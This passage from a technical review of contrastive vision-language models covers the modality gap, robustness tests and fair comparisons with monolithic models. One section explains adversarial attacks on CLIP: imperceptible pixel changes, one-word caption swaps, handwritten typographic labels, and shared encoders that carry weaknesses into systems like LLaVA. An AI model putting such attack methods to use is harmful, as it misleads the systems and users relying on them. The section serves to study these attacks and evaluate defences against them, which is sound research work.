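| delete the gap direction | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| delete it and rescale vectors to length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| subtract each modality's whole average and rescale | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

In the classification test, the first operation shifts every image vector by the same amount *c* along the gap direction *d*. The score for class *k* then changes by −*c*(*d* · *t*ₖ), where *t*ₖ is the text vector for that class. The class vectors have different coordinates along *d*, so their scores change by different amounts, and the shift changed 27% of the answers. Chowers and colleagues avoid this by removing from the shift any direction in which the texts vary, so that every score changes equally and the answers stay the same.

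Rescaling can do further damage by changing which caption ranks higher. Suppose that deleting the gap direction leaves two caption embeddings with lengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and similarities of 0.40 and 0.33 with an image. Rescaling both caption embeddings to length 1 changes the similarities to 0.50 and 0.55, so the second caption now ranks above the first.

When training closes the gap, it is similarly hard to tell what caused a change in accuracy. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO at a temperature of 0.7, the gap vanished, but accuracy on ImageNet was 15.5%, compared with 51.9% at CLIP's usual temperature. They then kept the temperature low and swapped the image and text vectors of 1% of the pairs in each batch, so that some wrong answers came from the same modality as the query. This reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.12, and accuracy on ImageNet was 54.0%. The drop therefore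 seems to have been caused by the high temperature rather than the missing gap. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) reports that a smaller increase in temperature, from 0.01 to 0.05 over the course of training, reduced the gap and improved retrieval.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to a model's quality. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps tended to do slightly better, apparently because of factors such as model size. After controlling for these factors, smaller gaps went with better performance. Closing the gap matters most when images and texts are ranked or grouped together. In Sharma and Saxena's searches over mixed images and texts, unmodified models ranked nearly every item of the query's own modality above the correct match. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-wise Semantics*,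 Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) found that closing the gap in training greatly improved the grouping of images and texts by topic but hardly affected ordinary retrieval.

### From random errors to chosen ones

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. The attacker calculates which small pixel changes would move the model's output most. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that CLIP's average accuracy across 14 datasets falls from 62.03% on ordinary images to 0.05% under a standard attack. The attack may change each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, which is a single step in an ordinary image file.

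Random noise is far less harmful than a deliberate attack of the same size because noise is spread over all directions, while an attacker can put the whole change into the most damaging one. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 numbers, so the typical component of a random change along any one direction is only 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, of its length.

In the two-dimensional example, closing the modality gap doesn't protect against an attack on the image. The boundary between "dog" and "frog" is the vertical line halfway between the captions, 0.6 from the photograph. Moving both captions upwards doesn't move that line, so an attacker still has to shift the photograph's vector by 0.6. The theorem by Chowers and colleagues concerns random errors in the captions, and their results don't show that closing the gap helps resist attacks on images.

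### Two ways in and a shared encoder

A dual encoder's answer depends on an image vector and a text vector, and an attacker can try to move either one. An ordinary classifier can only choose from a fixed list of classes, but in a shared space any phrase has a vector, and an attacker can try to move an image's vector towards it. An attack on the text may need to replace only one word, as in the altered captions that Vo and colleagues used. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) tests defences against attacks on images, on text and on both together.

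Systems that reuse the same encoder can share its weaknesses. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) states that most large vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, and Jia and colleagues name OpenFlamingo and LLaVA as examples. Since the encoder is public, an attacker can study it without access to the systems built on it. If the encoder produces a misleading vector for an image, the language model connected to it receives that vector. The systems may still respond differently, particularly if their builders have fine-tuned the encoder. Reuse also helps defenders, because a more resistant encoder that produces nearly the same vectors could replace the original in all of these systems.

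### Words that override the picture

Some attacks require no computation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues showed that a typographic attack, which uses a handwritten label, could make CLIP misidentify an object, such as an apple with a paper label that read "iPod".

Contrastive training makes this weakness likely. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as a brand name or book title. A model can easily find the right caption by reading those words, and the loss doesn't penalise it for doing so.

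In tests from April 2026, Jia and colleagues found that the weakness persists. They used RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels attached, and printed wrong class names onto ImageNet pictures. Maps of the image regions that influenced CLIP's answer shifted from the object to the words. SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2 relied on the words less, and mainly when the object was unclear. Added text also made models worse at outlining objects and answering questions.

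In CLIP, a few attention heads (small parts of a transformer layer that pass information between image patches) responded especially strongly to text. Turning off a single head changed accuracy by more than 15% in some cases. Jia and colleagues suggest removing such heads as a defence, but users who need a model to read signs and packaging should also test its reading before adopting this defence.

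### Adversarial fine-tuning and its price

The main defence against imperceptible changes is to train on them. For every training image *x*, the program searches for the worst small change δ and adjusts the image encoder *f* to reduce the resulting error:

minimise over *f* the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ)), with the maximum over all changes δ no larger than ε

TeCoA, the first such method for CLIP's zero-shot classification, uses labelled images and asks the encoder to match each altered image to the text for its class. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced FARE, which needs no labels. Its loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's vector for the altered image and the original encoder's vector for the unaltered one:

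*L* = ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*₀(*x*)‖²

If the new vectors stay close to the old ones, developers should be able to swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the language model.

Several methods from 2026 build on these. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* reports an average gain of 6.4% over FARE in accuracy under attack. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* uses richer descriptions of each class to generate the altered training images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* trains on web captions with the contrastive loss instead of using class labels. This made the image vectors drift, so the method also penalises large changes in them, which recovered much of the ordinary accuracy.

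These defences often reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports the average of unaltered and attacked accuracy alongside the separate figures, but the average alone can hide this loss. For plain CLIP the average is 31.04%. A hypothetical defended model with 45% accuracy on unaltered images and 25% under attack would average 35%, although it would be 17 points less accurate than CLIP on unaltered images. It would make fewer errors than CLIP only if attacks made up more than about 41% of the inputs, though a builder might still prefer it where a single successful attack does serious harm.

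Ordinary benchmarks may also miss some of the drawbacks of adversarial fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA did worse than plain CLIP on ImageNet-A and on mislabelled objects, although their accuracy on ImageNet was comparable. Training against tiny pixel changes evidently doesn't prepare a model for a large, misleading word in the image.

### Why both kinds of robustness need reporting

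Robustness to natural shifts and robustness to attacks are different quantities. Let *A*(*x*) be 1 if the model labels image *x* correctly and 0 otherwise. A test of natural shifts estimates the average of *A*(*x*) over a new collection of images. A test of attacks estimates the average of

min *A*(*x* + δ), with the minimum over all changes δ no larger than ε

which counts an image as correct only if the model also gets every permitted variant of it right. Suppose a model mislabels one in a billion of the slight variants of each picture. A new collection of photographs would almost never include one of those variants, so the model could score close to 100% on a natural shift. An attacker who found a bad variant of every picture would reduce its accuracy to zero.

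CLIP comes close to this pattern, with high effective robustness on sketches and other renditions but almost no accuracy under attack. The adversarially fine-tuned models have the reverse problem, resisting attacks better but doing poorly on ImageNet-A. Because neither score can replace the other, a builder should report both for the same version of the model, along with its ordinary accuracy.

Reports of attack scores should also state the size of the permitted change, which input the attacker could alter, what the attacker knew about the model, and the attack method. A weak attack may miss variants that a stronger one would find. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* gives results for AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, while *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* uses a single method with 20 steps of adjustment, so their scores are not directly comparable. Typographic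 attacks need a separate test because a limit on the size of pixel changes excludes them.

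## Setting up a fair comparison with a monolithic model

Most of the tests so far compare one dual encoder with another, or with an image classifier. Testing the claim that shared spaces do better than a monolithic model also requires a monolithic baseline, which is hard to choose because few current models are monolithic in every respect.

### Degrees of fusion

Models differ in how early, and in how many layers, image information enters the network that processes text (the fusion depth). An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, sort current models by fusion depth. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained models with and without a separate image encoder. With SigLIP 2 as the dual encoder, the range looks like this:

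| Design | Where image and text meet | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dual encoder | in the comparison of two output vectors | SigLIP 2 |
| contrastive image encoder feeding a language model | at the language model's input | Chen and colleagues' models with a SigLIP 2 encoder |
| image features injected at many layers | at several depths of the language model | Qwen3-VL |
| one network from the first layer | in every layer | Gemma 4 12B |

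Papers differ in what they mean by "late fusion". Schlarmann and colleagues use it for dual encoders, while An and colleagues use it for a pretrained image encoder attached to a frozen language model.

Many systems that people call monolithic contain a contrastively trained encoder. A test of CLIP against LLaVA, for example, compares CLIP with a language model that receives its images through CLIP. A model's family name is not a reliable guide to whether it has an encoder. An and colleagues list Gemma 4 31B among the models with an image encoder, but *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) describes Gemma 4 12B as encoder-free. Even an encoder-free model can inherit something from an encoder. EVE, for example, was trained to imitate a pretrained encoder's features. OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-4V, Luthra's main example of a monolithic model, so outsiders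 can't place it in the table.

### A shared space inside a monolithic model

A monolithic model may also form a shared space without a loss that explicitly aligns images and text. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in their middle layers, whatever the language or type of input. They ran 1,000 COCO images and their captions through LLaVA and Chameleon. At each layer, they measured the similarity between the vectors of matching images and captions, then subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. Matching pairs were closer, although neither model was trained to bring them together. However, LLaVA encodes images with CLIP, which was itself trained to match images with text, so Chameleon provides clearer evidence.

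To check whether Chameleon uses this space, Wu and colleagues gave it pictures with two colours and overwrote the internal vectors of one colour with a vector computed from colour words. If they replaced red with green in a red and blue picture, the correct answer became "green and blue". At the best layer, Chameleon answered correctly in over 80% of cases. The test had only 48 cases, using four colours, because Chameleon could not reliably recognise others. Even with its vectors unaltered, it failed harder questions, such as which country's flag has the two colours. The experiment is good evidence of a shared code for a few colour words, but it provides little evidence about whole scenes.

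Where a shared image and text space forms depends on the model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that interfering with a vision-language direction damages spatial reasoning at layer 5 in Chameleon and layers 3 to 8 in Qwen3-VL, but around layers 21 to 28 in BAGEL and Janus-Pro. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, similarly found that image vectors start to change earlier in models trained end to end than in models with an attached encoder.

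In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) report that image vectors in PaliGemma hardly change until the later of its 18 layers. When they copied the image vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, the model's output barely changed, whereas doing the same with text vectors changed it drastically. They conclude that the image vectors stay the same, but the output would also barely change if the late layers had mostly stopped using those vectors.

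Fusing text and image processing more closely doesn't guarantee a more shared embedding space. In *TorchUMM* (2026), OmniGen2 was the least unified design tested but had the closest match between its own text and image outputs. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) finds that the pattern of important components in Qwen2-VL differs between counting from text and counting from a picture.

### Whether separately trained models converge

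In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models improve, even if one model learned only from images and the other only from text. If so, a loss that imposes a shared space would add less.

The main evidence uses 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. For each pair *i*, a program finds the *k* nearest images in the image model's space, *N*ᵃ(*i*), and the *k* nearest captions in the language model's space, *N*ᵇ(*i*). The score is the average share of neighbours that the lists have in common:

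*s* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᵃ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵇ(*i*)| / *k*

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) shows that the score depends heavily on the size of the collection. With *k* = 10, it fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles as plausible neighbours, so the two models agree. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make.

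The lower score is still about 12,000 times the score expected by chance, compared with 14 times for the small collection, so some real agreement remains. But Koepke and colleagues argue that convergence on one representation would also require agreement in fine detail. They found stable agreement only when *k* grew in proportion to the size of the collection, and conclude that the models share coarse categories.

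Other critiques concern the measure itself. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for similarity that larger models show by chance. With this correction, the trend towards similar overall geometry disappears, but agreement about nearest neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that the 10 nearest of 1,024 items make up about 1% of the set, so even this "local" agreement is coarse.

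The hypothesis still has support. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that stronger language models agree better with image models when captions are clean and informative. On COCO and on a set of detailed captions, some pairs of separately trained models scored above 0.3. That is higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, but well below the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind of data. These results also come from 1,024 pairs, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves convergence up to a rotation. The proof applies only to models that learn by predicting one view's vector from another's, and only if the pairs in both modalities relate the same states of the world.

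### Knowledge that crosses over from language

A model can also transfer knowledge from text to images without a contrastively trained encoder. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected a frozen DINOv2 image encoder, trained only on images, to a frozen language model. They trained only a small network between the two, using questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" about 1,216 specific categories. In the strictest version, the training questions left out all 53 general categories, such as "animal".

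The combined model still recognised the general categories in new pictures well above chance. With random weights in the language model, it performed close to chance, so the knowledge that a koala is an animal must have come from text. Using SigLIP instead of DINOv2 made no significant difference, but three training runs are too few to show that the two are equally good.

The transfer also depended on the images. The model no longer generalised to "bird" when Xu and colleagues trained the connecting network to call kayaks "crow" and hummus "cardinal", but it generalised as well as before when they only swapped pictures among birds. Generalisation seems to require that a category's members look alike, as well as the rule that crows are birds.

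Monolithic models usually develop some alignment between image and text representations without an explicit loss for it, so a comparison should test whether imposing a shared space through a loss helps more than that alignment alone.

### Confounds and their controls

Two released models usually differ in much more than this loss:

| Difference | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| data | a pretrained encoder brings what it learned from its own training images | use the same pairs and the same pretraining for all models |
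| compute | longer training improves most scores | match total computation, including the encoder's pretraining |
| parameters | a larger model tends to do better under every shift | match sizes, and repeat at several sizes |
| language model | a strong one can reject implausible captions without the image | use the same text network and starting weights |
| resolution | more pixels or patches make small objects easier to recognise | match image size and number of image tokens |
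| answer format | picking from a list is easier than writing an answer | score the same list of candidates |

Zhu and Wu say that a perfectly controlled comparison of the two kinds of model isn't feasible because their training differs so much. That is true of released models, but researchers can control far more when they train new ones. Chen and colleagues trained models with and without an encoder at 11 language model sizes, using the same data, optimisation settings and number of image tokens for both. One important remaining difference was that the SigLIP 2 encoder had already been trained on other image-text pairs.

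Chen and colleagues also compare the computation each design needs to reach the same loss λ:

efficiency gain = *C*(reference, λ) / *C*(tested, λ)

A value of 0.5 means the tested design needs twice as much computation. Repeating this measurement at several losses is safer than comparing models at a single budget, because the ranking may change with scale.

The training loss can hide what a model gets from its images. In one of Ge and colleagues' encoder-free models, the loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training. Replacing the images with plain grey ones never raised it by more than 0.11, so almost all of the improvement came from better prediction of language. Ge and colleagues therefore calculate

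*L*(grey) − *L*(real) = [*L*(grey) − *L*(shuffled)] + [*L*(shuffled) − *L*(real)]

where "shuffled" means that the image's patches are in random order. The first bracket measures what the model learns from the patches regardless of their position, and the second what it learns from their arrangement. Recognising a colour may need only the patches, but reading a word requires their order.

Answer format needs particular care in binding tests. A dual encoder gives each image and caption a similarity, while a generative model gives the caption a probability, which also depends on how plausible the caption is. One way to reduce this effect is to subtract the score that the caption gets with a blank image:

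*s*(*I*, *C*) = log *P*(*C* | *I*) − log *P*(*C* | blank)

Suppose a picture shows a toy table on a plate. In this invented example, the model gives the correct caption a log-probability of −22 and the wrong caption, "the plate is on the table", −20, so it seems to prefer the wrong one. With a blank image, the values are −27 and −21. Subtracting these from the original values gives adjusted scores of 5 and 1, which favour the correct caption. A blank image is an unusual input, so a tester should repeat the calculation with unrelated photographs, and report the unadjusted scores too.

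### What Luthra's experiment leaves out

Luthra's proof of concept shows how an experiment can fail to test the claim it is meant to support. Luthra ran 200 text prompts through Mistral-7B, a language model, and recorded the vector at layer 15 for each. The prompts fell into four groups of 50: vision, language, cross-modal and reasoning. Luthra then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe each vector by a few active features from a learned list. The "monolithic" version was one autoencoder with 1,024 features, and the "modular" version was four autoencoders with 256 features each, one per group.

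Luthra measured stability by taking two prompts from the same group and dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. Stability averaged 55.7% with the single autoencoder and 71.1% with the four separate ones. The gain ranged from 3.8 points for language to 25.4 for reasoning.

The shorter lists might explain the gain, because an autoencoder with fewer features has fewer ways to describe two prompts differently. Luthra trained the right control, a single autoencoder with 256 features, and writes in the main text that the gain holds "at matched capacity". But according to the appendix, Luthra did not measure stability for this control. The small single autoencoder differed clearly from the large one in how concentrated the active features were (2.70 versus 3.23), so size alone can matter. Luthra also tested the autoencoders on the prompts used to train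 them.

Even with that control, the experiment could not show that a shared space helps, because it had no images, shared space, distribution shift or measure of accuracy. Both versions described vectors from the same monolithic network, and Luthra sorted the prompts by hand-assigned labels instead of letting a controller choose the module. Luthra presents the study as a test of specialisation only, and lists most of these limits.

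### A protocol

The core of a fair test is four models, which vary the architecture and the loss separately:

| | Caption-writing loss | Caption-writing and contrastive losses |
|---|---|---|
| separate image encoder | encoder feeds a text decoder | the same, with image and caption vectors also aligned |
| one network for both | encoder-free model | the same, with image and caption vectors also aligned |

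Comparing the columns shows the effect of imposing the shared space, and comparing the rows shows the effect of a separate encoder. All four models can use the same scoring method, in which the text decoder scores captions. A plain dual encoder is worth adding as a fifth model because it is what most builders would use.

1. **Match the training runs.** Start every model from random weights, and use the same pairs, image size and text tokenisation. Give each model the same number of trials for tuning its learning rate. The contrastive loss takes extra computation, so compare the models both after the same number of examples and after the same amount of computation. Use at least three sizes and three random seeds.

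2. **Hold out combinations.** Remove the same pairings, such as sketches of penguins or green cubes, from every model's images and captions. If the text network has trained on other text, remove the pairings there too, or at least use the same network in every model. Xu and colleagues' result shows that a language model can supply knowledge that the image training left out. Also train each design once with the missing pairings included, to find its upper bound.

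3. **Test natural shifts.** Compare the models' effective robustness, using one line fitted to a separate set of reference models. Include unusual backgrounds as well as sketches.

4. **Test binding.** Use BiSCoR-Ctrl or a similar swap test, and report the group score. Add runs with single objects and with blank images, which show how much each text decoder relies on plausibility.

5. **Remove the shared space, and check that it is gone.** The models without the contrastive loss are the main removal test. At every layer of all four models, measure how much closer images are to their own captions than to others. If this alignment is just as strong without the loss, the experiment has compared two models that both have a shared space.

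A model that must start from a pretrained encoder needs a different removal test. Ge and colleagues compare a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder with the same architecture trained from random weights. This separates the effect of the architecture from that of pretraining, but pretraining adds both extra images and alignment with text. A third encoder, trained on the same images without captions, would separate those two effects. Liu and colleagues' matched CLIP and DINO encoders are a suitable pair for this comparison.

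A researcher can also delete the directions in which image and caption vectors agree most after training the model. As a control, the researcher can delete the same number of random directions instead. If the shared directions matter especially for robustness, deleting them should lower accuracy on shifted images by more than expected from the drop on ordinary images.

### How many items a five-point difference needs

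When two models answer the same items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this to estimate the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false positives:

smallest difference = 2.802 √(*p*/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of items and *p* is the share that exactly one model gets right. The constant is the sum of 1.960, for the 5% false-positive rate, and 0.842, for the 80% detection rate. In the paper's example, 35 of 200 items meet that condition, so the smallest detectable difference is 8.3 points. A finding of "no significant difference" on those 200 items would therefore be weak evidence against a five-point gain.

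For a difference of five points, the formula becomes

*n* = *p* × (2.802/0.05)² ≈ 3,140 *p*

Suppose that in a pilot test, only the model with the contrastive loss gets 12.5% of the items right, and only the model without it gets another 7.5% right. The difference is five percentage points, and *p*, the share of items that exactly one model gets right, is 20%, so the full test needs 629 items.

| Items that exactly one model gets right | Items needed |
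|---|---|
| 10% | 315 |
| 20% | 629 |
| 30% | 943 |
| 47% | 1,477 |

The last row shows what to expect if the models score 60% and 65% and their errors are unrelated. Models usually fail on many of the same items, so testing both on one set reduces the number of items needed. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times over the formula for separate sets. By this calculation, Winoground's 400 items are enough only if *p* is below about 13%, while the 1,000 colour items in BiSCoR-Ctrl are enough up to about 32%.

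Making several comparisons requires more items, because each one adds another chance of a false positive. With ten comparisons, a simple correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.5%, which raises the number of items needed from 629 to about 1,065. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies corrections of this kind across all the comparisons.

Adding held-out combinations improves the test more than adding pictures of each, because items that share a class or a scene are not independent. If each combination has *m* pictures and the differences between the models have a correlation of *r* within a combination, the required number of pictures is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 pictures per combination and *r* = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the test needs about 1,825 pictures from 92 combinations. With only 15 held-out classes, as in Kempf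 and colleagues' experiments, and the same *r* and *p*, the smallest detectable difference would not fall below about 10 points, however many pictures were used.

Random seeds add error that more test items can't remove. Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each design has three runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 1.2 points from training alone. Detecting a five-point difference would require more training runs, or roughly 1,190 independent test items instead of 629.

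## What comparisons with monolithic models have found

None of the comparisons reported here includes all four models in that protocol. The best controlled one varies whether images get their own encoder, but it leaves out the contrastive loss. Others compare a dual encoder with a joint model, but the two also differ in training data, size or both. The least controlled evidence comes from commercial systems tested without regard to their design.

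### Equal data and equal computation

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch. In the early-fusion models, a single linear layer turned patches of 14 by 14 pixels into tokens, and one transformer processed them together with the text. In the late-fusion models, an image encoder built like CLIP's processed the patches first and passed its output to the transformer. Both kinds learned only by predicting the next token, mainly on a mixture of 45% captioned images, 45% web documents containing images and 10% plain text.

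The late-fusion models in this experiment had a separate image encoder, but they weren't dual encoders because no loss pulled image and text vectors together. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a separate image encoder, not of imposing a shared space.

Shukor and colleagues matched computation, which they estimated as

*C* = 6*ND* for early fusion and *C* = 6(*N*ₑ*D*ₑ + *ND*) for late fusion

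where *N* is the number of parameters in the main transformer, *D* the number of training tokens, *N*ₑ the number of parameters in the image encoder and *D*ₑ the number of image tokens. Equal computation does not mean equal size. Suppose half the tokens come from images. An early-fusion model with 1.5 billion parameters then costs as much to train as a late-fusion model with a billion parameters in each part, because the encoder runs on only half the tokens. The late-fusion model has two billion parameters in total.

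With computation matched this way, the two designs were about level. The loss fell in proportion to *C* to the power −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion, so ten times the computation lowers it by about 11% in either case. Early fusion was slightly ahead among small models, and the difference shrank as the models grew. It also trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning on the same instructions, two models with 1.5 billion parameters scored as follows:

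| Test | Late fusion | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 69.4% | 69.3% |
| GQA (questions about objects and relations) | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| OKVQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | 25.8% | 28.1% |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| average | 46.8% | 47.6% |

A difference of 0.8 points between two individual models is weak evidence for either design. An and colleagues call early fusion the "optimal pinnacle" of multimodal design, a much stronger claim than this difference supports.

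The main experiments did not test shifted data. The validation sets came from the same sources as the training sets, and no test held out a style or a combination of concepts. VizWiz, whose photographs are often blurred or badly framed, is the closest to a natural shift, and the two models differed by only 0.4 points on it.

In one variant of the early-fusion model, each layer had eight alternative blocks, called experts, and a small learned router sent every token to one of them. This model averaged 48.2%. That figure is not directly comparable with those of the models without experts, because this model has more parameters in total, although each token uses only some of them. Some experts came to handle mostly image tokens and others mostly text, especially in the first and last layers. When Shukor and colleagues fixed the division in advance, with one block for images and one for text,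 the models did worse. Some specialisation therefore seems useful, but a network can learn it without a separate encoder.

Among the studies reported here, Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison at 11 sizes comes closest to being a successor. However, its models with an encoder had a head start because the encoder was already pretrained. Shukor and colleagues show how long such an advantage can last, having started some early-fusion models from a language model already trained on two trillion tokens. Models trained from scratch needed fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens to catch up on captions, but might need up to a trillion on web documents and plain text. If a comparison stops before the models trained from scratch can catch up, its results partly reflect the head start.

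A pretrained encoder can also be a handicap when its training left something out. Boppana, Yun and colleagues, in *Multimodal Concept Mapping*, trained image encoders to classify simple shapes by size, colour and form, but withheld up to eight of the 15 properties. They then connected each encoder to a frozen language model and fine-tuned the combination on pictures with every property. Accuracy on the withheld properties was still much lower, and training the encoder further only partly helped. But the withheld properties also had invented names and a smaller range of training questions, so language may explain some of the difficulty. Training an encoder-free model on the same pictures would show whether the separate encoder is the cause.

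### Familiar nouns in unfamiliar sentences

In an older study, *Visually Grounded Concept Composition*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2021) compared separate encoders with a joint transformer on the same captions. They trained VSE, which encodes images and captions separately, and ViLBERT, whose image and text layers exchange information, on the same 29,000 Flickr30K photographs, each with five captions. Both models used image features from the same object detector and text layers from the language model BERT. They trained ViLBERT without its usual pretraining on image-text pairs, but it had greater capacity than VSE. ViLBERT is also not strictly monolithic, since it depends on a separate object detector.

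To test new combinations, the researchers reduced captions to patterns such as "something running on something". They dropped COCO images whose captions contained unfamiliar nouns, and from the rest picked the 1,000 whose patterns differed most from those in training. Each score is the share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first out of 1,000.

| Test images | VSE (separate) | ViLBERT (joint) |
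|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | 46.8% | 50.9% |
| COCO | 25.6% | 30.5% |
| COCO, unfamiliar patterns | 21.8% | 24.4% |

ViLBERT was better on all three sets, but its lead shrank on the unfamiliar patterns. The last two rows are the fairest test of recombination, because both involve moving from Flickr30K to COCO. From the first of these rows to the second, ViLBERT lost 6.1 points and VSE lost 3.8. ViLBERT's odds fell to 74% of their earlier value and VSE's to 81%. The joint model was therefore more accurate but not more robust to new combinations, and it may have been slightly less robust. The evidence for a difference in robustness is weak, since chance alone could produce a gap of about two points between the two drops. When trained on COCO and tested on unfamiliar patterns from Flickr30K, the models nearly tied, with VSE at 23.4% and ViLBERT at 24.0%.

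A third model, Composer, built up a caption's meaning by following its grammatical structure, using the image at each step. It reached 29.2% on the unfamiliar COCO patterns. But when the researchers trained on all of COCO instead of a sample the size of Flickr30K, ViLBERT overtook it, with 46.6% to 44.2% on transfer to Flickr30K. They suspect that Composer was too small to benefit fully from the extra data. A design that wins with 30,000 images may lose with more, so a matched comparison at a single small scale can be misleading.

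### Coloured shapes, one at a time and in pairs

Pearson and colleagues matched the fine-tuning data of three models but not their pretraining. The models were CLIP, the joint model ViLT, and a diffusion classifier based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The classifier adds noise to the picture and chooses the label that best helps the generator predict that noise.

The test pictures showed combinations of four shapes and eight colours that were missing from the fine-tuning set.

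| Task | Chance | CLIP | ViLT | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one object, all 32 labels | 3.1% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 99.5% |
| two objects, three unfamiliar labels | 33.3% | 80.2% | 99.3% | 72.8% |
| two objects, five labels including swaps | 20.0% | 23.4% | 83.5% | 73.0% |

With two objects in the image, CLIP's score fell sharply once the labels included swapped ones, such as "yellow cone" for a yellow cube beside a cyan cone, while ViLT's fell by only 16 points. This is the clearest advantage for processing image and text jointly in any comparison reported here, but it is specific to binding, which means matching each attribute to the right object. With a single object, ViLT was the worst of the three models and made mistakes such as calling a cyan cone blue.

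ViLT, which processes images and text jointly, gained this advantage only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it scored 29.1% on the task with swapped labels, below CLIP's 34.3%. Fine-tuning raised ViLT's score by 54 percentage points and lowered CLIP's by 11. Plausibly, ViLT's architecture makes binding easy to learn, but its pretraining did little to reward learning it. CLIP had far more pretraining data, so a shortage of images doesn't explain its lower score after fine-tuning.

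The diffusion classifier complicates the contrast between joint and separate processing. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP-family text encoder, but it uses the vectors of individual words instead of one vector for the whole prompt. The classifier's success fits the earlier finding that a small transformer over frozen encoders can recover colour pairings from patches and words. However, its binding is unreliable, with an accuracy of only 51.9% on combinations seen in fine-tuning, compared with 73.0% on new ones.

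CLIP, ViLT and the diffusion classifier could not reliably tell left from right. When the wrong labels reversed the relation or swapped the shapes, CLIP scored 34.8% and the diffusion classifier 38.3% on new arrangements, and Pearson and colleagues describe ViLT as hardly better than chance. CLIP's score varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The benefit of joint processing for colours may therefore not extend to spatial relations.

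### Blurred pictures and misspelt captions

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, tested released models, whose training differed in many ways. They applied 17 kinds of alteration to images, including noise, blur and simulated snow, and 16 kinds to captions, including typing errors and paraphrases. They used a language model to check that altered captions kept their meaning. For retrieval, they added up recall at ranks 1, 5 and 10 in both directions and measured the share of this total that a model lost:

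loss = (clean score − altered score) / clean score

| Model | Flickr30K images | COCO images | Flickr30K captions | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 21.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 8.3% | 14.7% | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| TCL, zero-shot | 24.2% | 22.1% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 10.0% | 13.3% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 8.7% | 13.1% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

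CLIP coped much better than ViLT with altered images, but zero-shot CLIP did slightly worse than ViLT on altered COCO captions. CLIP's separate encoders could explain its advantage on images, but Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reason may be its large training set, which would agree with the training-data experiments described earlier.

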